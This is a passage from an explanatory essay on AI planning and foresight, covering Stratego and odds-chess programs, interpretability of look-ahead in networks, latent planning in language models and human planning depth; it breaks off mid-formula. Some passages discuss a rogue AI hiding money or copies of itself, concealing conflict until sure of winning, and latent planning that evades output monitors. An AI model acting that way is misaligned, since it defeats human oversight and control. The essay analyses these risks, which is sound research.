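Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, describe a program called Ataraxos that deals with this problem. It learned from games against itself, without searching, because searching slowed the production of games too much to be worthwhile. The researchers then trained a *belief network* to estimate what each hidden piece is from what has happened so far. During a game, Ataraxos plans each move as follows:

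1. The belief network generates many complete boards that would fit what Ataraxos has seen.
2. For each move it is considering, Ataraxos plays forward up to 40 plies from these boards, choosing the moves for both sides with its trained network.
3. The network estimates the chances of winning from the positions where this play stops, and Ataraxos averages the estimates for each move.
4. Ataraxos makes the moves with better averages more likely, without departing far from what its network originally recommended.
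5. It picks a move at random using these new probabilities.

Suppose Ataraxos is deciding whether to attack an unknown piece. It wins the fight on 70 per cent of the generated boards, where its chance of winning the game averages 65 per cent, and loses it on the other 30 per cent, where that chance averages 35 per cent. Attacking therefore gives an average chance of 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 35, or 56 per cent. If waiting gives 54 per cent, Ataraxos attacks more often than it would using its network alone, but not every time. It needs to stay unpredictable because an opponent could otherwise work out its pieces from its moves.

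Ataraxos searches as if its opponent would play the way it does, without modeling the particular person it faces. Predicting how a rival will respond is one of the links between foresight and control, but in a two-player zero-sum game, a program can beat a rival without information about the rival's habits if it plays well enough to take advantage of the rival's mistakes.

### How much the search adds

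Sokota and colleagues measured the strength of Ataraxos with different amounts of search. Each simulated continuation counts as one *rollout*.

| Depth of search | Rollouts | Seconds per move | Elo rating | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.004 | 2095 | 2091 to 2100 |
| 10 plies | 200 | 0.26 | 2169 | 2153 to 2186 |
| 10 plies | 1,000 | 0.46 | 2189 | 2165 to 2215 |
| 40 plies | 200 | 0.50 | 2189 | 2164 to 2216 |
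| 40 plies | 1,000 | 1.26 | 2218 | 2177 to 2266 |

With 1,000 rollouts, the first ten plies add 94 points and the next thirty add only 29, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The returns shrink, as they did in chess, but the two experiments are not directly comparable because Fritz tries to consider every sensible reply, while Ataraxos follows a sample of likely ones. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo ratings describe Stratego imperfectly, partly because the players choose so many moves at random.

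Two changes to the search made Ataraxos weaker. When the researchers replaced the belief network with estimates that assume the opponent moves at random, the rating fell from 2218 to 2148, so more than half of the benefit of searching may come from good guesses about the hidden pieces. When they let the search depart freely from the network's original recommendations, the rating fell to 1733. At that level, Ataraxos would score about 11 per cent against the version without search.

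According to Sokota and colleagues, the unrestrained search had learned to exploit quirks of the network that played the opponent's moves, and other opponents don't share those quirks. Jiang and colleagues found the same danger in their work on inaccurate models. Sokota and colleagues' program knew the rules perfectly and was wrong only about its opponent, yet it did far worse with unrestrained search than with no search.

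### Ataraxos against people

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, a four-time world champion whom one veteran of the game calls the best player ever. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, for a score of 85 per cent. The following month it won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the world championship. *Nature* published the work in its issue dated October 1, 2026, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

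The researchers arranged the match in ways that should have helped Niemeijer. He had three weeks, received extra money for each win or draw, and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Twenty games are too few to show how large the program's advantage is, but they leave little doubt that it was the stronger player. Top players seldom beat one another by such a margin.

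Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the game, gives a rough idea of how much search helps against a person. Without search, Ataraxos beat Niemeijer with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search, it beat him with 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws, although he had learned something about its style between the two series. Its score rose from 55 to 67 per cent, but with 50 games in each series, a difference of that size could still be luck.

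Players who studied the program's games said it was better than people at long-term positional play and at playing with incomplete information. When it was behind, it stalled and harassed its opponent in ways that some of them considered rude. It also seemed strangely lucky to them, as if opponents always made the moves that suited it. These are only impressions, but they are close to what one would expect to feel when playing against someone who sees further. The games lasted between 165 and 1,420 moves, so a 40-ply search covered only a small part of most of them. Most of the program's long-term judgement must therefore have come from its training.

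That training used about 160 million games and cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, excluding the experiments that led up to the final training run. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, played about 5.5 billion games in training. Sokota and colleagues estimate that this would cost between $3 million and $4.5 million.

DeepNash, a Stratego program published in *Science* in 2022, reached third place in the rankings of the Stratego website Gravon, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Sokota and colleagues give this result less weight because most strong players had already left the site and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and Niemeijer was among the players who beat it.

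A similar method has since worked in a faster game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a real-time online war game, using four graphics processors for seven days. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

### Simulators, allies and equal starts

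All these programs practised in an exact copy of the game they would later play. The Stratego simulator could process about 10 million moves per second on one graphics processor, and the one for Generals.io was faster still. These simulators made training cheap, and Sokota and colleagues claim only that their approach is within reach for problems that have "fast, accurate simulators". A company planning to enter a new market has no exact copy of it to practise in. It could simulate its customers and competitors, but a strategy might win 160 million simulated contests by exploiting errors in the simulation, much as the unrestrained search exploited quirks in its imagined opponent.

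The rules also fixed who was on whose side, and no player could change sides. This was true even when Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos in games with more than two players, where search also helped. In Hanabi, all the players work together, and their average score rose as more of them used search. In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, two players form a team against a third, and Ataraxos did better with search than without it.

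The opponents also usually started on equal terms. In Heinz's matches, both copies of Fritz had a full set of pieces, so the results cannot show how much extra depth would make up for a missing knight.

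## Handicap matches: how much material better play can offset

Chess players of unequal strength can even up a game with *piece odds*, a handicap in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. These games are the closest thing in chess to a contest between people and an AI system that plans better than they do but starts with less money, equipment and authority.

### An amateur against Stockfish

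In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal described playing the program Stockfish at various odds. The blogger's estimated rating was 1100, and Stockfish's was about 3550. On equal terms, the Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of less than one point in a million games.

| Stockfish starts without | Usual value in points | The amateur's results |
|---|---|---|
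| its queen | 9 | won 9 games out of 10 |
| both bishops | 6 | won 2 games out of 4 |
| a rook | 5 | won 1 game out of about 50 |
| a knight | 3 | lost every game |

The amateur won by avoiding large mistakes and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Without its queen, Stockfish has 30 points of material against 39, so the amateur starts with 30 per cent more. If both sides then lose all their knights and bishops, the amateur leads 27 to 18, or by 50 per cent, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. Removing a rook instead helped the amateur much less, because a rook does little in its corner until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the material.

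Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, where you can predict the winner without knowing the details. The blogger titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that for any level of intelligence, some imbalance of resources is too large to overcome. People might have a lead of that size if they discovered a rogue AI early. But titotal admitted that the experiment shows very little about how large the lead would need to be.

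Extra material is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. In a passage that titotal quotes, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that an extra knight offsets a rating gap of about 1,000 points when the weaker player is close to international master, the title below grandmaster. The figure falls to about 600 points for a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, because children give away pieces so often that one more hardly matters.

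### Why Stockfish plays these games badly

Readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent for this test. It searches for the move that does best against perfect replies, but a player without a queen loses to perfect replies whatever they do. Its search therefore does little to favor moves that are hard for an opponent to answer.

Suppose a program is a rook down against a strong human, and a solid move would give it a 10 per cent chance of winning. It could instead set a trap. If the opponent finds the right reply, the program's chance falls to 2 per cent; otherwise it rises to 60 per cent. If strong players find the reply 70 per cent of the time, the trap gives the program a chance of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 60, or about 19 per cent. A program built to assume perfect play would still choose the solid move, because it would rate the trap at only 2 per cent.

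Kaufman discusses a real case in the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). Black could either give up a rook, which was as good as resigning, or allow a forced checkmate that began with a brilliant sacrifice. Kaufman preferred allowing the checkmate, because even a grandmaster might miss it.

### Programs that expect human mistakes

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Since early 2024, volunteers have adapted it to play handicap games against people on the website Lichess. They first used a setting called *contempt*, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker. Ordinary Leela networks still played large handicaps badly. According to Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, they seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board.

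The volunteers then trained networks for these games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes practice games in which Leela played without a knight against a program that imitated strong human players. In the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, one of the trainers explains that the two sides never swap colours, so the network learns how to play a piece down as one colour and how people play as the other. Between 100,000 and 500,000 games were enough because the volunteers started from a strong network, whereas AlphaZero needed 44 million to learn chess from nothing.

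The other large change was to the search. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, starts from the tree search that AlphaZero uses, which gives more and more of its trials to whichever replies turn out best for the opponent. Joshi's version treats the program's own moves in the same way, but handles the opponent's replies differently:

1. It searches the replies normally until it has made a fixed, small number of trials.
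2. It records what share of those trials each reply received.
3. From then on, it picks replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they prove to be.

In the trap example, suppose the limit is ten trials and the search tries the right reply seven times and the mistake three times. From then on, it keeps the opponent's chance of making the mistake fixed at 30 per cent while searching more and more deeply for ways to exploit it. An ordinary search would soon give nearly all its trials to the right reply and abandon the trap.

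Joshi compared the two methods in games at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Giving the program 25 times as much computation made it weaker with ordinary search, because it found the opponent's perfect replies and stopped setting problems. The same increase made it much stronger when the search used a better model of the opponent. Extra look-ahead therefore helped here only in combination with the second link between foresight and control, predicting how others will respond. Joshi estimates that the new search added about 150 Elo points against people online.

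### Rook odds in Jerusalem

Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes an event on November 29, 2025, at which 19 players met at a Jerusalem chess club to play Leela under much stricter conditions than online games usually have. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and could win prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed, where each side has only a few minutes per game, and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer with one graphics card.

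In 31 of the 38 games, Leela started without a rook. Its opponents in those games ranged from players rated 1900 to an international master rated 2463.

| Opponents at rook odds | Games | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Titled players | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |

A *performance rating* is the rating at which a player would be expected to get the score they got against the opponents they faced. Leela scored 71 per cent against players with an average rating of 2166, which corresponds to a rating 155 points higher, or 2321. Because it played only 31 games, its true level at these odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 2220 to 2460.

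Some features of the event make the figure harder to interpret. Most of the players at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their official ratings, so the performance rating may be too low. On the other hand, players who won in the first round moved to knight odds for the second, so Leela did not face them again without a rook. Leela also tends to allow an early draw by repetition when it is doing badly. Weaker players accepted these draws and stronger players played on, which helps explain why Leela performed better against titled players.

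People had to play almost perfectly to beat Leela with an extra rook. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score by comparing their moves with Stockfish's analysis, and nobody won with a score below 97 per cent. Some players scored 90 to 92 per cent and lost, and some scored 94 and only drew. Humans won only five games, so 97 per cent is not a firm threshold.

Leela also won both games at knight odds, one of them against the top-rated international master. At two-knight odds, it won one game, drew three and lost one. From all these results, the Lc0 project estimates that at this speed a human would need a rating of about 2400 to play an even match at rook odds, and about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, at knight odds.

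These are the project's own estimates, and the person who wrote the report also ran Leela during the match. The games are public, so anyone can check the results, but the break-even ratings depend partly on the writer's judgement.

### Grandmasters at blitz speed

Leela does much better when its opponents have less time. In the games below, the human usually had three minutes plus two seconds per move. The last row probably includes the games in the second row.

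| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, from February 2025 | 39 | 11 | 9 |

Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, did better at knight odds than his peers. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman (2025) reports that other players in the top 50 had scored only 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, without a win. In the match at rook odds, Nakamura also moved first in eight of the 14 games, as Kaufman notes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025).

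In March 2026, Kaufman, who runs the programs at home, offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela played without its queen and its opponent without a knight, a difference of six points of material. According to Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave the players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize. He had a losing record on his first day but finished ahead 20–14, and said that earlier practice against Leela at full queen odds had helped. A second challenge, in which Leela plays without either knight, opened on March 21.

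The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that such fast games prove little, because people make "dumb errors of blindness" in them. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) agreed that Leela's performance would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said that titled players are hard to persuade to play long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in them. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against the top 50 and 2321 in the Jerusalem match (2417 against the titled players there). Extra thinking time for its opponents seems to lower Leela's performance rating by roughly 500 to 600 points.

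Casual online games probably overstate Leela's strength for other reasons too. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an outsider's analysis of games on Lichess, suggests that people stop playing or choose a smaller advantage once they start winning, and that they copy Leela's fast pace. One commenter added that people may resign early because the games are unrated.

### How Leela wins

Leela wins by keeping the position complicated until its opponent has made enough mistakes. It avoids exchanges because, as Kaufman points out, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The amateur sought exchanges against Stockfish for the same reason. Leela also often keeps the position closed, with the pawns blocking one another, so that its opponent can't easily use the extra material without giving some of it back.

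It will also deliberately worsen its own position. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in these games creating tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the player giving odds may have to sacrifice a few pawns as well.

In Jerusalem, according to Lc0, few of Leela's wins came from obvious blunders. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, and then usually won through the opponent's further small errors. A long game gives a small advantage time to add up, as in the contest where one player wins 51 per cent of exchanges. The players who beat Leela in the queen-for-knight challenge needed more than 70 moves on average. At full queen odds, however, Kaufman says that a person usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

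All these methods depend on the opponent's mistakes. With perfect play, an extra rook wins easily, so a player in Jerusalem with an ordinary chess program on a phone could have beaten Leela. Likewise, people who face a superior planner may not need to match it if they have a reliable tool to check their decisions. In titotal's terms, a less intelligent AI that people control might defeat a more intelligent one that they don't, if the weaker AI has enough extra resources.

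### What carries over

The handicap people need to compete with Leela has grown quickly. In early 2024, the Lc0 project estimated Leela's Lichess rapid rating at about 1800 without a queen and about 2250 with the queen-for-knight handicap. By March 2026, it estimated Leela's blitz rating with the queen-for-knight handicap at about 2800. Rapid and blitz ratings are not directly comparable, and faster games favour Leela, but these differences probably don't explain all of the 550-point gap. Some of the improvement came from better hardware, and most of it probably from the new training and search.

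Even the first version of the new program casts doubt on the queen-odds result in the 2023 experiment. The amateur had a Lichess rapid rating of 1600, so the Elo formula gives an expected score of about 24 per cent in rapid games against a program rated 1800. With the same extra queen, the same player won 90 per cent of games against Stockfish. The difference comes from the new program's greater skill at exploiting human mistakes, although Stockfish was already far stronger than any human at ordinary chess.

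An estimate of how much material is enough therefore holds only for opponents people have already faced. A government that tested its defences against today's AI systems could not assume that the same margin would protect it from a later system, or even from the same system trained to overcome those defences. But Leela still loses to the best players at large enough odds, which is consistent with the broader claim that resources can outweigh better play.

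The balance is much harder to judge outside chess. The players in Jerusalem each faced Leela alone, whereas companies and governments can form coalitions, share what they learn and check one another's decisions. A clever opponent might break up such a coalition, though, and titotal lists betrayal among the real-world features that favour the more intelligent side. Secrecy is another, because an AI system could hide money or copies of itself, although people could also hide how they monitor it.

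Leela also has to start every game from a losing position. An agent outside chess could decline the contest and cooperate until it was stronger, and one reader of the 2023 experiment argued that a superintelligence would not let people discover the conflict until it was sure of winning. People can sometimes decline too, by refusing a deal or switching off a machine. Even in chess, a player who only wants to avoid losing can largely avoid the contest. In the thread about Nakamura's match at rook odds, a forum member with a Lichess rating of about 2080 reported drawing five of 14 games against Leela and losing the other nine. In the three draws he posted early on, he blocked the position with pawns and then moved a knight or his king back and forth until the game ended.

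Finally, programmers could build realistic imitations of Leela's opponents from a huge number of recorded games, and Leela could lose to those imitations thousands of times without consequence. An AI system trying to outmanoeuvre a government could not practise like that, and a single failed attempt might lead people to shut it down.

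## Whether trained networks and human experts really look ahead

A player who gives up a rook and wins may have calculated the whole combination, or may have recognised the kind of position in which such sacrifices tend to work, and the result is the same either way. The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations, where there are few similar cases to recognise. Nobody can check what Kasparov saw before he gave up his rook, but researchers can read and alter every number inside a neural network.

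### Grandmaster-level chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without searching. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. During a game, the network scores every legal move and the program plays the best one, without working through any replies.

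The network can't have memorised its answers, because nearly every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. The largest version solved 95 per cent of the 10,000 test puzzles, getting every follow-up move right, although only about 1 per cent of the puzzles began from a position in the training data.

| Program | Rating in a tournament between programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
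| Ruoss and colleagues' network, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's move-choosing network, no search | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 search trials per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search still adds a great deal to playing strength. It raised Leela's rating by 566 points, and by the Elo formula the new network would score only about 9 per cent against the version of Stockfish used to train it.

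In blitz games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions that programs play on, people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

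Some of its other weaknesses come from having no memory of the game. The network's only input is the current position, so it cannot detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. Its training data also gave every forced checkmate a value of 100 per cent, so it did not learn to prefer a checkmate in three moves to one in five. When it is winning easily, it may therefore switch between two winning plans without finishing either. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repetitions, and used Stockfish to choose among the network's top moves once they all seemed certain to win. The rating of 2895 therefore includes a small contribution from these additions.

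One would expect a player with excellent judgement but no plan to dither. But a program without a search routine could still look ahead inside its network, where each layer builds on the one before. In a comparison of smaller networks of equal size, those with two layers solved 55 per cent of puzzles, those with four solved 41 per cent, and those with eight or more solved about 80 per cent. Extra layers might allow step-by-step calculation or just better recognition, and puzzle scores cannot distinguish the two.

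### A future move inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internal workings of the network that suggests moves in Leela before any search begins. Without search, this network has a Lichess rating of over 2600.

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its choice should depend on information about h4, although no piece moves there until White's next move.

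The network makes this testable because it keeps a separate set of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, and updates them in 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues used a method called *activation patching*:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability it gives to the right move.
2. Change one detail of the board so that the network prefers a different move, run it again, and save the activations.
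3. Run the original puzzle once more, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

For most squares, the replacement had little effect. For the square where White's *next* move would land (h4 in the example), the average effect in the tenth layer was large enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The average effect for the most influential of the other squares, excluding the square of the first move and the square the researchers had changed, would have cut it only to about 37 per cent.

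Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the landing square of White's next move back to that of the present move. They cut this connection, which is one number among about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less.

Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small separate model that extracts a particular fact from a network's activations. It identified White's next move, two plies ahead, with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network, so the first probe was mostly extracting the answer from Leela rather than solving the puzzles itself.

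These results are good evidence that Leela's network represents one of its own later moves and uses it to choose its current move. They do not show how often it does so, because Jenner and colleagues kept only 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, the ones that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Most of these began with a sacrifice that the opponent immediately captured, and the effects were smaller in those that did not.

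*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies, the player's third and fourth moves. The fifth ply clearly mattered in some kinds of puzzle and barely at all in others. The probe's accuracy for the seventh ply was low, though still better than on an untrained network, so the seventh ply is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

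Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines of play. Disturbing the activations for a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it compares alternatives. But Cruz could not rule out pattern matching. The network may have learned that certain arrangements of pieces tend to lead to certain later moves, without working out each position in between. Such a shortcut would work well in ordinary chess but might fail if the rules changed.

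### Right answers that the network discards

A network can also find a winning line and play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at any given layer. In thousands of puzzles, it had the right move at an intermediate layer but ended up choosing a different one. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

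The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was working normally in these cases, but the style of play changed. The right move was usually part of a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of the puzzles the network replaced it with a quiet move, one that neither captured nor gave check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers bias the network towards safe moves, which are sensible in most games. When they adjusted the activations to reduce the weight on safety, the network solved 72 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

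The adjustment also made the network fail some puzzles that it had solved before, so caution sometimes helped. But the experiment shows that a system can work out more than its choices reveal. A safety test that only records what an AI system does could miss a plan that the system has computed but not used, and a small change in training might lead the system to use it.

### Plans that form while a network waits

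Leela's network learned from moves that an earlier version had chosen by searching, so its look-ahead could be a compressed copy of that search. The puzzle game Sokoban is a cleaner test. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network that learns this game by trial and error, without being given a model of the rules, a search routine or examples of planning. The network is *recurrent*, meaning that it feeds its activations back into itself, which it does three times before each step. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first step, which suggested planning but did not prove it.

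In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, from the activations for each square, whether the player would next step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would next leave it and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and when a route turned out to be blocked, the network often replaced it with a longer one.

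Bush and colleagues then changed these plans. In puzzles with a short and a long solution, they altered the activations so that the network represented the short route as one it would not use and the start of the long route as one it would use. When they altered the final layer, the player walked the long way round in 99 per cent of attempts and pushed a box the long way round in 81 per cent. Random alterations of similar size produced these results in only 28 and 4 per cent of attempts, so the plans do guide the network's behaviour.

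The plans also improved with extra time. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the routes their probes found became steadily better predictions of its later moves. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time around when it began to represent these routes clearly.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied the same design on harder puzzles and found that waiting mainly prevents hasty mistakes. In puzzles that the network could solve only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. Waiting for six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports the same gain from showing the network the first position ten times.

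The network had also learned to take extra time to plan. Early in a puzzle, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other puzzles. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

Their probe could predict at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps before they happened. That is much further ahead than the seven plies in Leela, but Sokoban has no opponent and no chance events, so a good route stays good. Half the standard training puzzles have solutions of 30 steps or fewer, so 50 steps covers most puzzles from start to finish.

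Researchers disagree about how the network arrives at its plans. Bush and colleagues think the process closely resembles a search that extends many routes in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network assigns values to competing plans and picks the best, and found none, though they have low confidence in this result. The network may instead keep repairing a single plan.

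In either case, look-ahead can develop without anyone building it in. A regulator trying to identify long-term planners could not rely on finding a search routine in their code, because this network plans without one.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. They can write out a plan before following it, and people can read that plan. It is harder to tell whether they also plan without writing the plan down. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen call this *latent planning* and warn that it could let a model scheme without alerting the people who monitor its output.

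*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An internal representation of "rabbit" controlled the ending, and when the researchers altered that representation, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed.

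Hanna and Ameisen count a model as doing latent planning only if it represents a later word in a way that causes it to write that word, and the same representation shapes the words before it. The second condition is the important one, because a probe can predict the future output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though such a model needs no plan.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this in five versions of the Qwen-3 model, with between 0.6 and 14 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. One task was to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that already represents "accountant" should write "an" instead of the more common "a". The two smallest versions always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. When the researchers switched off the representation of the later word, models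 that had succeeded got "an" wrong more often. When they amplified it fivefold, models that had failed did much better.

This planning is very short-range, since the model needs to look only one word past the article. In rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it in advance, but rarely shaped the rest of the line to suit it.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models already hold information about the coming rhyme at the line break, just before they begin the second line of a poem. They studied three families of openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters, and their probes found more of this information in larger models. To see whether the models used it, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem that needed a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, 63 per cent of the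 second lines then ended in the other rhyme. The same change had little effect on the largest Qwen and Llama models, which kept drawing on the rhyme word in the first line until it was time to rhyme.

The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of poems, and the true rate could plausibly be from 48 to 78 per cent. But the contrast with the other models is large, and it shows that size alone does not produce this kind of planning, because the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma.

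*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in both rhymes and question answering. Its findings may differ from Ma and Rui's partly because the two papers count different things as planning. *What's the plan?* requires a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, which that line's last word might provide. Ma and Rui require the model to use information stored at the line break itself.

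The planned word in these couplets was eight tokens away on average. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequency. So latent planning seems to appear when a task demands it, and nobody has yet shown it reaching much beyond a line of verse. If stronger models have the same limit, they would have to write down any longer plan, and people could read it. But most of this research uses fairly small open models, and latent planning has so far tended to grow with scale, so relying on that limit would be unwise.

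### How far ahead people look

Researchers cannot patch a person's activations, so they use a person's moves to infer how far ahead that person looks. One useful game for this is a version of four-in-a-row where two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board. According to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, the board allows about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions. That is too many for anyone to memorise, but the game is simple enough to learn in a minute.

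In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people plan further ahead in this game as they become more expert. Their model of players' choices combines a value function, which scores patterns on the board, with a search that repeatedly extends the most promising line of play. Researchers fit the model to a person's moves to find how much search best explains them. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* notes that the model describes people's decisions well in the laboratory and online.

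*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* has a version of the model based on people with hours of practice, in which the search extends 636 positions per move and reaches a depth of about five plies. Experienced players therefore seem to look about as far ahead as Leela's network does, and they do so by ignoring nearly all of the roughly 45 million five-move sequences possible from an empty board. As the paper's title suggests, people thinking about a game they have never played use quicker and shallower simulation.

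People also adjust their planning depth to the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* gave participants gem-collecting puzzles that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. The study compared their first attempts with the choices of eight computer planners, each with a different depth. At every level, the planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required matched the participants best. Five plies is therefore not a fixed limit on human foresight, though a puzzle with no opponent is easier to plan than a game.

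These depths are less certain than the results from networks. Ruoss and colleagues' program often plays as if it had calculated many moves ahead, and someone who saw only its moves could easily overestimate how far it searches. The four-in-a-row model reduces this problem by estimating judgement and search separately, but if its estimate of an expert's judgement is too low, its estimate of how far the expert searches may be too high.

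The tasks are also very short. A game of four-in-a-row ends after at most 36 moves, and planning a rhyme means looking ahead only to the end of the line. Someone who plans over months has to remember the plan, notice when events have made it obsolete, and resist abandoning it for something more urgent. None of these experiments tests those abilities.

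## Language-model agents on long tasks: how well they hold to a plan

An agent that runs a business for a year has to remember what it ordered last month, notice when a supplier stops delivering, and stick to a budget while dealing with small problems. *Language-model agents* are language models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. In early 2025 they often failed badly at this kind of work, but they have improved quickly since. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better planning, because the best-known measurements record only whether an agent finishes the task.

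### METR's task time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures a task time horizon:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR averages their successful times to get the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

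The curve has roughly the form

1 / (1 + (t/T)^k)

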